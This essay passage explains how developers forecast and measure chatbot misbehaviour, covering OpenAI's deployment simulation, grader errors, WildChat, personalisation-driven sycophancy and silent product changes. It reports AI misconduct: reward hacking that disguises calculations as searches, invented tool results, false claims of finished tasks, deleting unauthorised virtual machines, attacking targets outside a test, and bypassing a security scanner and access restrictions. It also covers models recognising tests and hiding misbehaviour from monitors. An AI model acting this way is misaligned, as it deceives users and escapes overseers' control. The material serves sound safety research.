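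4. The researchers add any new fault to their list and write instructions for a grader, an AI model that decides whether a reply shows a particular fault. They then freeze the instructions. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader reads real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare its count with the forecast.

Freezing the instructions prevents the researchers from adjusting the definition of a fault until the forecast looks right.

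The simulation calculates the misbehaviour rate, r = Σ w(c) × f(c), using weights w(c) from the old model's conversations and fault probabilities f(c) from the new model. The forecast can therefore be wrong if people use the new model differently, which changes the weights, or if the model behaves differently in the replay than in the product, which changes the probabilities.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation doesn't show how the user would have responded or what the model would have done next. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve their estimates.

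### What is in the sample

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All used the slower "Thinking" versions. The graders looked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful or forbidden content, such as harassment or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search.

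The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations by OpenAI employees, and all traffic from business accounts, the API and the programming tool Codex. They also left out every conversation with an attached file, because their software could not process attachments. The sample therefore could not include the dispute about invented quotations from a scanned PDF or the historian's conversations about her scans.

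### Measured rates for GPT-5.4

The table shows the number of flagged replies per 100,000 for eight of the 20 categories. The first column of figures shows the measured rate for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 268 | 127 | 322 |
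| Claims to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Sexual content that breaks the rules | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Encourages unhealthy emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |

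The first four faults are close to dishonesty as defined here, and each occurs in roughly one reply out of 300 to 500. Suppose the woman with 200 conversations had received 1,000 average, independent replies from GPT-5.4. The chance that none of them contained even the most common fault would be only 4% (0.99678^1000). If the graders are right, someone who has received that many replies and noticed no lie has most likely missed a few misleading ones. But her rate could be much lower than average, since she mostly asks for help with emails, recipes and letters.

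### How good the forecasts were

The most basic question about a new model is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses real requests that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison is limited to the nine kinds of forbidden content that the existing test covers.

| Cases counted | Direction right, simulation | Direction right, difficult prompts |
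|---|---|---|
| Nine kinds of content, rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Nine kinds of content, every change | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| All categories, rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 84% | not available |

The difference between 92% and 54% is five cases. Three of them concern extremism, where none of the models gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts, and the researchers counted the tie as a miss. That is fair, since a developer who relied on that test would have had no warning. But without the extremism cases, the scores are nine out of ten and seven out of ten, which is a small lead.

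The simulation also predicts how often a fault will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a general audience, reports that the median forecast across all the models was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but copying the previous model's rates would probably have produced a high correlation too, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others.

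#### The assumption that nothing changes

Copying the previous model's rates costs nothing, so a useful method should do better. To test this, the researchers scored each forecast p against the K flagged replies among N real ones, using

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N.

The score is best (lowest) when p equals the share of flagged replies. Deployment simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

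A few common faults largely determined this average. The simulation predicted the threefold rise in misstated tool results almost exactly, and this gain roughly offset its loss on claims that the model's own reasoning contradicted. Much of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, which the simulation underestimated by a factor of 21.

The simulation beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the nine that changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably say that large changes matter most to a developer. But an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on faults that changed a lot, and nobody knows before the release which faults will.

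How the GPT-5.4 forecasts look also depends on which version of them one counts:

| Version | When the researchers made it | p-value against no change | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised | 20 April, after release but before they saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | After they saw the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

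The researchers revised the forecasts because they had made the simulation more realistic. The later corrections fixed errors in the comparison figures. One error was a typo that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268 and made the simulation look better. The only forecasts made before the release were not significantly better than either alternative at the usual 0.05 level. They published all three versions and say that the last result should not count as confirmation.

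The Decoder's news article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and the 54% but omits the comparison with the previous model's rates and the forecast that was 21 times too low.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model presents a calculation as a web search. The answer may be accurate, but the user is misled about how the model reached it. OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to reward.

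Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was more common than any other misaligned behaviour the researchers tracked. OpenAI had no grader for it at the time because nobody had defined it. Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.1 write new replies in conversations from the older GPT-5, then ran their automated audit on those replies. The audit flagged calculator hacking, although GPT-5's original replies contained no examples of it. The researchers conclude that they would have found the problem before release if the audit had existed then.

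This is the best evidence that a simulation can reveal a fault nobody was looking for, but it is a single case. The researchers already knew about the fault, and it was common. It is still unclear whether the audit would detect a rarer or better hidden fault.

#### Why the same fault defeated a later forecast

To find the source of their forecast errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. Because the contexts and the model were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates had to come from the replay itself or from chance. This difference explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

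Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that which runs ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this. Tools pose a more fundamental difficulty. A replay can reproduce the true rate of browser misuse only if the model has the same browser it will have after release, and web pages, files and services keep changing. This did not affect every fault involving tools, since the forecast for misstated tool results was accurate.

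In agentic use, a model may call tools hundreds of times during a single task. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the very damage the developer wants to predict. For their experiments on programming, the researchers therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 tasks on which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4, and gave the second model four kinds of help:

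- the record of the original task, including any tool failures
- a copy of the program code from that time, on which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services.

Another AI model then saw the real and simulated continuations of a task and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, which is close to chance. A more capable judge might still see a difference.

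### The method in regular use

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on its safety tests, with each major model. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) no longer calls these forecasts experimental. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much since GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for that model with real use. The fifth step, which is meant to check the method's accuracy, was therefore missing.

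For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI compared a simulation of the model's behaviour with a simulation of another model's, instead of with real use. The ratio between the two estimates is right as long as the simulation distorts both models' behaviour equally. For example, if it catches only half the cases of a fault for each model, both estimates are too low, but their ratio is still correct.

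Sol was forecast to falsely claim to have finished a task about 30% less often, conceal uncertainty 10% less often and produce 40% more forbidden sexual content (a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies). The graders found no calculator hacking. OpenAI treated a change as real if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, about two would pass this test even if nothing had changed.

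A separate simulation of programming work inside OpenAI predicted that Sol would more often do things a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it deleted work on three others without asking.

Two months later, the next model did better in the same kind of simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 programming tasks and 73 for Sol. Allowing for chance, and assuming the flags are independent, Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70% of Sol's. Less serious flags, for faults such as overstated success, were far more common, appearing in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol.

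The ChatGPT rates in the table above are all below 0.4% of replies. Different graders produced the chat and programming figures, and a programming task involves much more work than a chat reply, so the gap between the figures does not measure how much worse a model behaves in agentic use. But the gap fits what Greenblatt reported about Anthropic's models.

### What a grader counts

Comparing forecasts with real use tests the forecasts but not the grader. Suppose a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies. The grader catches every case but also wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000, which adds about 10 flags. The forecast and the measured rate after release could both be 20 per 100,000, even though half the flags would be wrong.

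False alarms also make improvement look smaller. If the next model halves the true rate from 10 to 5, the measured rate falls only from 20 to 15. As with a user's suspicions, the share of flags that are false grows as the fault gets rarer. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 report that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours, and that its grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise than other graders.

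OpenAI has found mistakes of this kind in its other tests. In its report on GPT-5.5, it traced one score on the difficult prompts to requests to translate text with forbidden content. Such translations didn't break its rules, but someone had to read the conversations to discover this.

Graders can also miss faults, and they rely heavily on the model's written reasoning to identify dishonesty. In the study, a claim counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that it is untrue. This is a sensible way to separate dishonesty from error, which users can hardly ever do from the chat window. But if a model stops writing down such doubts, its measured rate of dishonesty will fall even if it misleads people as often as before.

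Part of the fall in flags from Sol to Astra could reflect less revealing reasoning. The programming simulation identified misbehaviour by judging the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. This explanation is less likely for the serious flags, because deleting data or disabling a safeguard leaves traces in the model's actions. It is more likely for flags about reports that overstate success.

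### A developer measuring its own product

OpenAI, which sells the product, chose the categories, wrote the graders' instructions and decided which conversations to leave out. It also controls when the results appear. Nobody outside the company can rerun the study on the same conversations, because they are private.

The published work still gives some grounds for trust. The researchers registered their hypotheses and scoring rules in advance, reported that the main comparison with the previous model failed, and made corrections that weakened their own results. These practices cannot reveal a fault that the company prefers not to track, and outsiders cannot check whether the graders apply a definition as described.

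Leaving out people who opt out of data collection or use temporary chats can bias the results even if the developer is entirely candid. These people may discuss more sensitive matters than others, though this is a guess. Suppose they send 20% of all messages and encounter a fault in 30 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 10 for everyone else. The true rate is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 per 100,000, but the sample gives 10. A larger sample of the same users would not reduce this error.

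Enlarging the sample would improve the measurement of rare faults, but only slowly. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling, and OpenAI has announced a method called LASER for choosing the conversations most worth evaluating.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outsiders could run a deployment simulation if they had suitable conversations. One public source is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published with identifying details removed.

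Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They compared the rates of faults in these replies with the rates in real use. On average, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly ranked two models by their rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

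*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives somewhat different figures because it includes two more models, GPT-5 and o3. It reports that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a fault that occurs in one reply out of 100 from one that occurs in one out of 100,000, but not to show whether a new model produces a fault twice as often as the old one.

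The collection's age and contents explain some of the errors. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, 3% contain only a greeting, and few involve tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for the six faults they consider most relevant to agentic use were about 37 times those for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-fold average error they report for a group of eight faults that includes all six.

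Those six faults include fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, misstated tool results and false claims to have finished a task. WildChat is therefore weakest on the honesty questions users would most like an outsider to answer. It did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the same rate as in real use, even though nobody in 2023 had talked to a model that did this.

Outsiders also can't see the model's private reasoning. When researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and related faults rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the study by Williams and colleagues, and from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold in the study with more models. Both increases are modest, but estimates of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. A reader of the final answer can't easily tell whether the model had doubts.

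Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, which could compare the WildChat estimates with real use. An independent group could apply the method to any company's model but would need that company's help to make the same comparison. The WildChat conversations also came from people using OpenAI's models, so the estimates might be less accurate for other companies' products.

### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They sent 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They did not give it a list of faults to look for, because companies set different limits on what a model may say.

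They then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an auditing tool made by Anthropic. Petri uses AI to stage long artificial conversations designed to draw out serious misconduct, such as deception or resistance to human oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order in both.

The agreement is surprising because the conversations have so little in common. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. The first is that a model's behaviour in ordinary chats reflects a general tendency that also shows under pressure. An ordinary sample would then give some evidence about dangers too rare to appear in it. The second is that Petri's overall score depends largely on common weaknesses, such as invented facts or poor judgement about what to refuse. Both methods would then measure general quality, and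 neither ranking would give much evidence about serious misconduct.

The models' release dates may explain part of the agreement between the two methods. Scores from both followed a similar trend over time, and if newer models generally do better on any such test, two unrelated tests will rank them in a similar order. Comparing models released in the same month would be more informative. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's separate scores for the most serious kinds of misconduct would also help.

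Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models, since all of them follow similar policies. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this is weak evidence against such a bias. The ranking's agreement with Petri, a competitor's tool, is better evidence, because a strong bias towards OpenAI would probably have produced a different order.

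### Other measurements

Anthropic also ran automated monitoring on real transcripts from its programming tool, and found that the final version of Claude Mythos Preview covered up misbehaviour in fewer than one in a million of them. This rate is not comparable with OpenAI's 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, because those flags cover a much wider range of faults. A summary that exaggerates success, like those Greenblatt described, may not count as a cover-up. The true rate could also be higher, because the monitoring may miss some cases.

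Outside institutes can study faults that would rarely appear in a representative sample. Before Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute gave it simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Such tests can show that a model is capable of serious misconduct and what makes that misconduct more likely, but they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use, since hardly any user sets up these conditions.

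### What users can add

OpenAI already pools one kind of user report, ChatGPT conversations that users have flagged as containing a factual error. It gives these conversations to new models and measures how often they make any error and how often they repeat the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors much less often, and OpenAI reports a further improvement with Astra.

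The company says that error rates on conversations flagged by users are much higher than in ordinary use. This selection also complicates comparisons between models. Suppose a model gets a certain question wrong half the time, and a user flags one of the wrong answers. Half of the model's new attempts will be right, although it has not improved. A developer therefore has to compare models on fresh replies to the same questions. Even then, the model whose errors supplied the questions is at a disadvantage, because they are questions it tends to get wrong.

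User-led audits, in which ordinary people search for faults as they did for Tolsdorf and colleagues, also provide little evidence of how often faults occur. But users can investigate conversations that OpenAI's sample leaves out, such as those with attached files. They also know things about their own work that a grader doesn't. Greenblatt could tell that a program was still running its old code, while an AI reviewer that saw only the model's summary might have accepted the claim that the work was done.

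User reports are therefore most useful for deciding what to measure. For example, if several users report that an AI system invented quotations from scanned documents, researchers could count invented quotations in a random sample of conversations about scanned documents.

Users could also supply the sample. Sheahan and Carroll call for newer public collections, made with users' consent, that include long conversations and tool use. They also want developers to check these collections against private data. Such a project could avoid the bias of screenshots by having software pick each volunteer's conversations at random, instead of asking for the ones the volunteer finds interesting. It would still miss people who never volunteer and conversations that volunteers withhold.

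## Why a deployed model is not a fixed population

Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of a town's residents support a new bypass. The residents have their views before the pollster arrives, and most will give the same answer whoever asks. The share of supporters is therefore fixed, and a random sample of 1,000 people will usually come within about three percentage points of it. If two pollsters get very different results, one of them has probably drawn a bad sample.

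A chatbot generates each reply only after a user sends a message, and the content depends on the context, the model version and how the company has set the model up. Two users can therefore get very different results from the same product without either having drawn a bad sample. The calculations for the woman with 200 conversations instead treated her chatbot's replies like the population of a town, with a fixed share of them misleading.

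### What can change a misbehaviour rate

The earlier formula, r = Σ w(c) × f(c), gave each context a fixed chance of a fault. A fuller version is

r = Σ D(h) × p(fault | h, version, settings),

where D(h), like w(c) before, is how often context h occurs. The chance of a fault now also depends on the version of the model and on the settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers.

Both terms can change. D(h) changes when students return to university or when a company adds memory to its product, and the probability changes when the company replaces the model or alters a setting.

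A chatbot might wrongly agree with users in 1% of conversations when it has no stored notes about them and in 11% when it does (these figures are invented). If 10% of conversations involve notes, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. If the company then turns memory on for more people and the share of conversations with notes rises to 30%, the overall rate doubles to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11% = 4%, although the model is the same. Users who already had memory and users who still lack it see no difference.

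The overall rate can also stay the same while users' experiences change. If a new version never wrongly agrees without notes but does so 20% of the time with them, the rate across the original mix of conversations is still 2%. A published figure would show no change, but the model would wrongly agree with users with memory turned on almost twice as often as before.

### The same question from different people

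*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's replies change when it has information about the user. Fourteen models answered 3,298 messages, each written for one of 953 invented people and designed to tempt a model into agreeing when it should not. The models answered with different material in their context, and an AI grader counted cases of inappropriate agreement. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of the 299 examples checked.

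| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the person | +7.0 |
| A profile of someone else | Little change |
| The person's profile, then a long conversation about science, mathematics and code | +2.4 |
| The person's profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.5 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
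| A long conversation about science, mathematics and code | −1.5 |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement and with 14% of those that signalled a lot. A user who hates contradiction and one who invites it could therefore both accurately describe the same chatbot in different ways. Because the people were invented and the messages were meant to cause trouble, these figures show how sensitive the models are, not how often they wrongly agree in ordinary use.

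Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller experiment with real people's conversations, reported in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts in which readers of a web forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The table shows how often the advice did not suggest any wrongdoing by that person, and how this changed when the model also received a student's conversations or a short memory profile distilled from them.

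| Model | Without context | Change with the conversations | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it was based on. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than the information about the user. The results for GPT 5.1, the most recent of the five models, show that memory does not have to make a model more agreeable.

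The students' conversations could also affect answers on politics. When a model could infer a student's views from those conversations, the student rated its explanations of government policy a quarter to half a point closer to those views on a four-point scale. Two people who ask for a neutral account of the same policy may therefore get differently slanted ones, and each may find theirs fair.

The woman with 200 conversations has had memory switched on for about a year. The system had no notes about her at first and now has many. If she did most of her checking in the early months, she checked replies written in contexts that no longer occur.

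### Long conversations

The context also grows within a single conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. In its example, the chatbot correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to catch risks that emerge gradually. Akbulut and colleagues found a milder problem in a two-day pilot of their relationship-advice trial. The model escalated the emotional content of some conversations, so they changed its hidden instructions before the main trial.

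The effect of conversation length alone is harder to measure. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for behaviour such as flattering users, posing as a human or offering themselves as a substitute for human company. The models broke the researchers' rules more often in 229 longer conversations than in replies to opening messages. But the researchers had picked conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply followed the rules and a later one broke them. That selection favours later messages that are likely to prompt violations, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of length.

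Instructions about a model's manner can also lose their effect. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model chatted with itself and drifted noticeably from its assigned personality within eight rounds. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers instructed three models to be sarcastic or cold for 100 turns. The sarcasm faded, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models, and the cold versions became warmer. A user who tells a chatbot to be blunt may therefore get blunt replies at first and gentler ones later. The second experiment tested manner, so it doesn't show whether instructions about honesty fade too.

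### Changes behind the same name

A chatbot can change while its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared how much misbehaviour rates varied from week to week while one model was in service with how much they changed when the next model replaced it. The median across categories was higher for the week-to-week variation, but among the categories that varied most, the larger changes came with new models.

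They warn that OpenAI updated the hidden instructions and made other adjustments during those periods, so changes in users' requests do not explain all of the variation. For a user, though, these adjustments are part of the problem, because they change the system she talks to. Chance probably explains some of the variation too. A fault that appears in 10 of every 100,000 replies would appear about twice on average in a weekly sample of 20,000, but could easily appear four times or not at all.

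#### Faults that reached some users

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how some users got worse replies than others because their requests went to the wrong servers. On 5 August 2025, the company began sending 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August accidentally increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. On Amazon's cloud service, which offers the same model, the share of misdirected requests never exceeded 0.18%.

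Two other faults overlapped with this one. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes excluded the most probable next token, and the same request could work on one try and fail on the next.

The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 2% of requests go wrong and each user sends 100. If each request were routed independently, 87% of users would get at least one bad reply (1 − 0.98^100). If each user's requests were routed in two blocks of 50, only about 4% would get any, but those users would get at least 50 each, and the other 96% could truthfully say they had seen nothing wrong.

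Anthropic received contradictory reports of this kind, but at first could not distinguish them from the usual mix of praise and complaints. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quoted the company's notice about the Sonnet 4 fault on 9 September, five weeks after the fault began. The notice described the share of affected requests as "a small percentage", but the share of users who encountered the fault could have been much larger.

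#### Three changes in spring 2026

Claude Code users complained again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Dates | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | Faster replies that users found less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | In sessions left idle for over an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn | Forgetful, repetitive behaviour |
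| 16 to 20 April | A new hidden instruction limited the length of replies | Worse programming, with a 3% drop on one test |

In the formula, the first change affects the settings, and the other two affect the context. None of them replaced the model or changed the API, so a researcher who tested the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic had explained the first change in a message inside the product, but users could not have known about the bug, which Anthropic itself needed more than a week to confirm.

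InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions and found that the model had shifted from studying code first to editing it straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims. Still, her dated records had an advantage over memory because they let her compare the system's behaviour in different weeks.

### When the system recognises a test

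A model can receive signs that a conversation is a test, just as a town's residents may know that they are talking to a pollster. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises, or reasons, that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2. In the first, a separate copy of the model read each transcript and decided whether it came from a test or real use. In the other two, an AI monitor read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had written while answering.

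| Measure | Tests for scheming or cheating | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The written reasoning says that this is a test of the model's conduct | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The written reasoning considers how somebody oversees or grades the model | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

The separate copy recognised ordinary programming and mathematics tests just as reliably. It relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When the researchers replayed real conversations to the model, all three measures came within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. This similarity to real use is one of the main advantages of deployment simulation.

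A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. The first measure shows only that the transcripts contain enough clues for a model to recognise a test when asked to look for them. The second and third show that the subject of testing came up without a prompt. To show that recognition changes behaviour, researchers would have to run the same task with and without the clues and compare the faults. OpenAI's monitor classified thoughts about testing as affecting the model's decisions more often in the tests than in replayed conversations, but that is an interpretation of the model's written reasoning.

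Many of the real conversations that the separate copy misclassified as tests came from users who were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The participants who tried trick questions in the study by Tolsdorf and colleagues may have produced similar conversations.

Suppose a model shows a fault in 1% of the conversations it takes for tests and in 4% of the others, and recognises tests as often as the separate copy did. A standard test would measure a rate of about 1%. In ordinary use, where the model would take 5.4% of conversations for tests, the rate would be 0.054 × 1% + 0.946 × 4%, or about 3.8%. A suspicious user with a list of trick questions might see a rate closer to 1%, and so get a less accurate picture than she would from ordinary use. If recognising tests didn't change the model's behaviour, the rate would be 4% everywhere, however easily the model recognised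 them. A model could also show more faults in tests than in ordinary use, if it takes more risks when it treats a situation as unreal.

### Training on approval

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, which affects how well users can judge a reply's honesty from its pleasantness. Pleasantness is evidence of honesty only to the extent that honest replies are pleasant more often than misleading ones. Suppose that, before such training, 80% of honest replies and 40% of misleading ones are pleasant, and that there are nine honest replies for every misleading one. The ratio of honest to misleading replies among the pleasant ones is then 9 × 80/40, or 18 to 1. If training makes 95% of honest replies and 90% of misleading ones pleasant, the ratio falls to 9 × 95/90, or 9.5 to 1, and a pleasant reply is only slightly more likely to be honest than a reply picked at random.

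The evidence that ratings reward undue agreement is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices between replies. In two of them, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival in roughly 30% to 35% of pairs and less agreeable in 20% to 25%. In the third, Community Alignment, the two shares were almost equal. Much of the preference for agreement was for agreeing with claims that deserved it. When users made unfounded claims about morals or relationships, visitors to the website Chatbot Arena clearly favoured agreement, but the raters in Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly favoured replies that didn't agree. The researchers did not train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much a weak preference would grow in training.

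They did find a second way in which training could encourage undue agreement. Developers also use AI judges to score replies against written criteria. The team had a model write criteria for 20 attractive values, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoid correcting a user's factual errors. The team then trained copies of a small Llama model, each on criteria that stressed either a value or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, copies trained toward a value wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for copies trained toward the opposite. For supportiveness, the gap was 6 points.

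These effects are modest, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce them. With 20 values chosen at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment still shows how a developer who aims for kindness could unintentionally make a model somewhat more likely to agree when it shouldn't.

### From chat to long tasks

In a chat, the user supplies much of the context, whereas in agentic use the model's own actions produce most of it, because each file it opens or command it runs adds to its context for the next step. The contexts that occur in agentic use therefore depend on the model as well as the user, and many never arise in a chat.

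Longer tasks are also more likely to include an action the user did not permit. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of such an action, a single reply almost never includes one, but a 500-step task has a 39% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999^500).

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which a limited group inside the company was using. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only in an internal channel, but results for the task's public benchmark were supposed to go to a public code site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on its outside access, then posted the results publicly. In another case, it tried to get other systems' private solutions and disguised a credential after a security scanner had blocked it.

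OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions when OpenAI replayed earlier incidents. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor, but no outside group has confirmed this.

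Earlier models gave up when they met such restrictions. Part of their good record may therefore reflect a lack of persistence or skill, and a more capable version may not behave as well. The credential incident also shows that a model can be honest about unsafe behavior. The model stated openly, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was bypassing the scanner. A user who had correctly learned from years of chat that a model is candid would still not have known how it would act when a restriction blocked its goal. Greenblatt's complaints, too, came mostly from long tasks.

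### The same fault in every copy

If 1,000 users report that a chatbot gave them the same answer about a bridge's safety, they may all be repeating one mistake, because they consulted copies of the same model. Their agreement can therefore add little, whereas independent reports from 1,000 residents would be strong evidence that the bridge is unsafe. With 1,000 replies to one question and a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent replies.

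The users' reports are better evidence of how often the system fails, because people ask different questions. But the users share the model, and often its hidden instructions and tools. The instruction that Anthropic added on 16 April made three Claude models worse at programming at the same time, so even the experiences of users who had chosen different versions were not independent.

Asking another company's model should give more independent evidence, though how much more is uncertain, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and two models with web search may find the same false page.

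Shared faults have one advantage for users. One person who carefully documents a fault warns everyone who uses the same system in similar contexts, and a single repair can remove it for all of them. By contrast, clients who discover that their accountant is careless learn little about other accountants.

### How much stays the same

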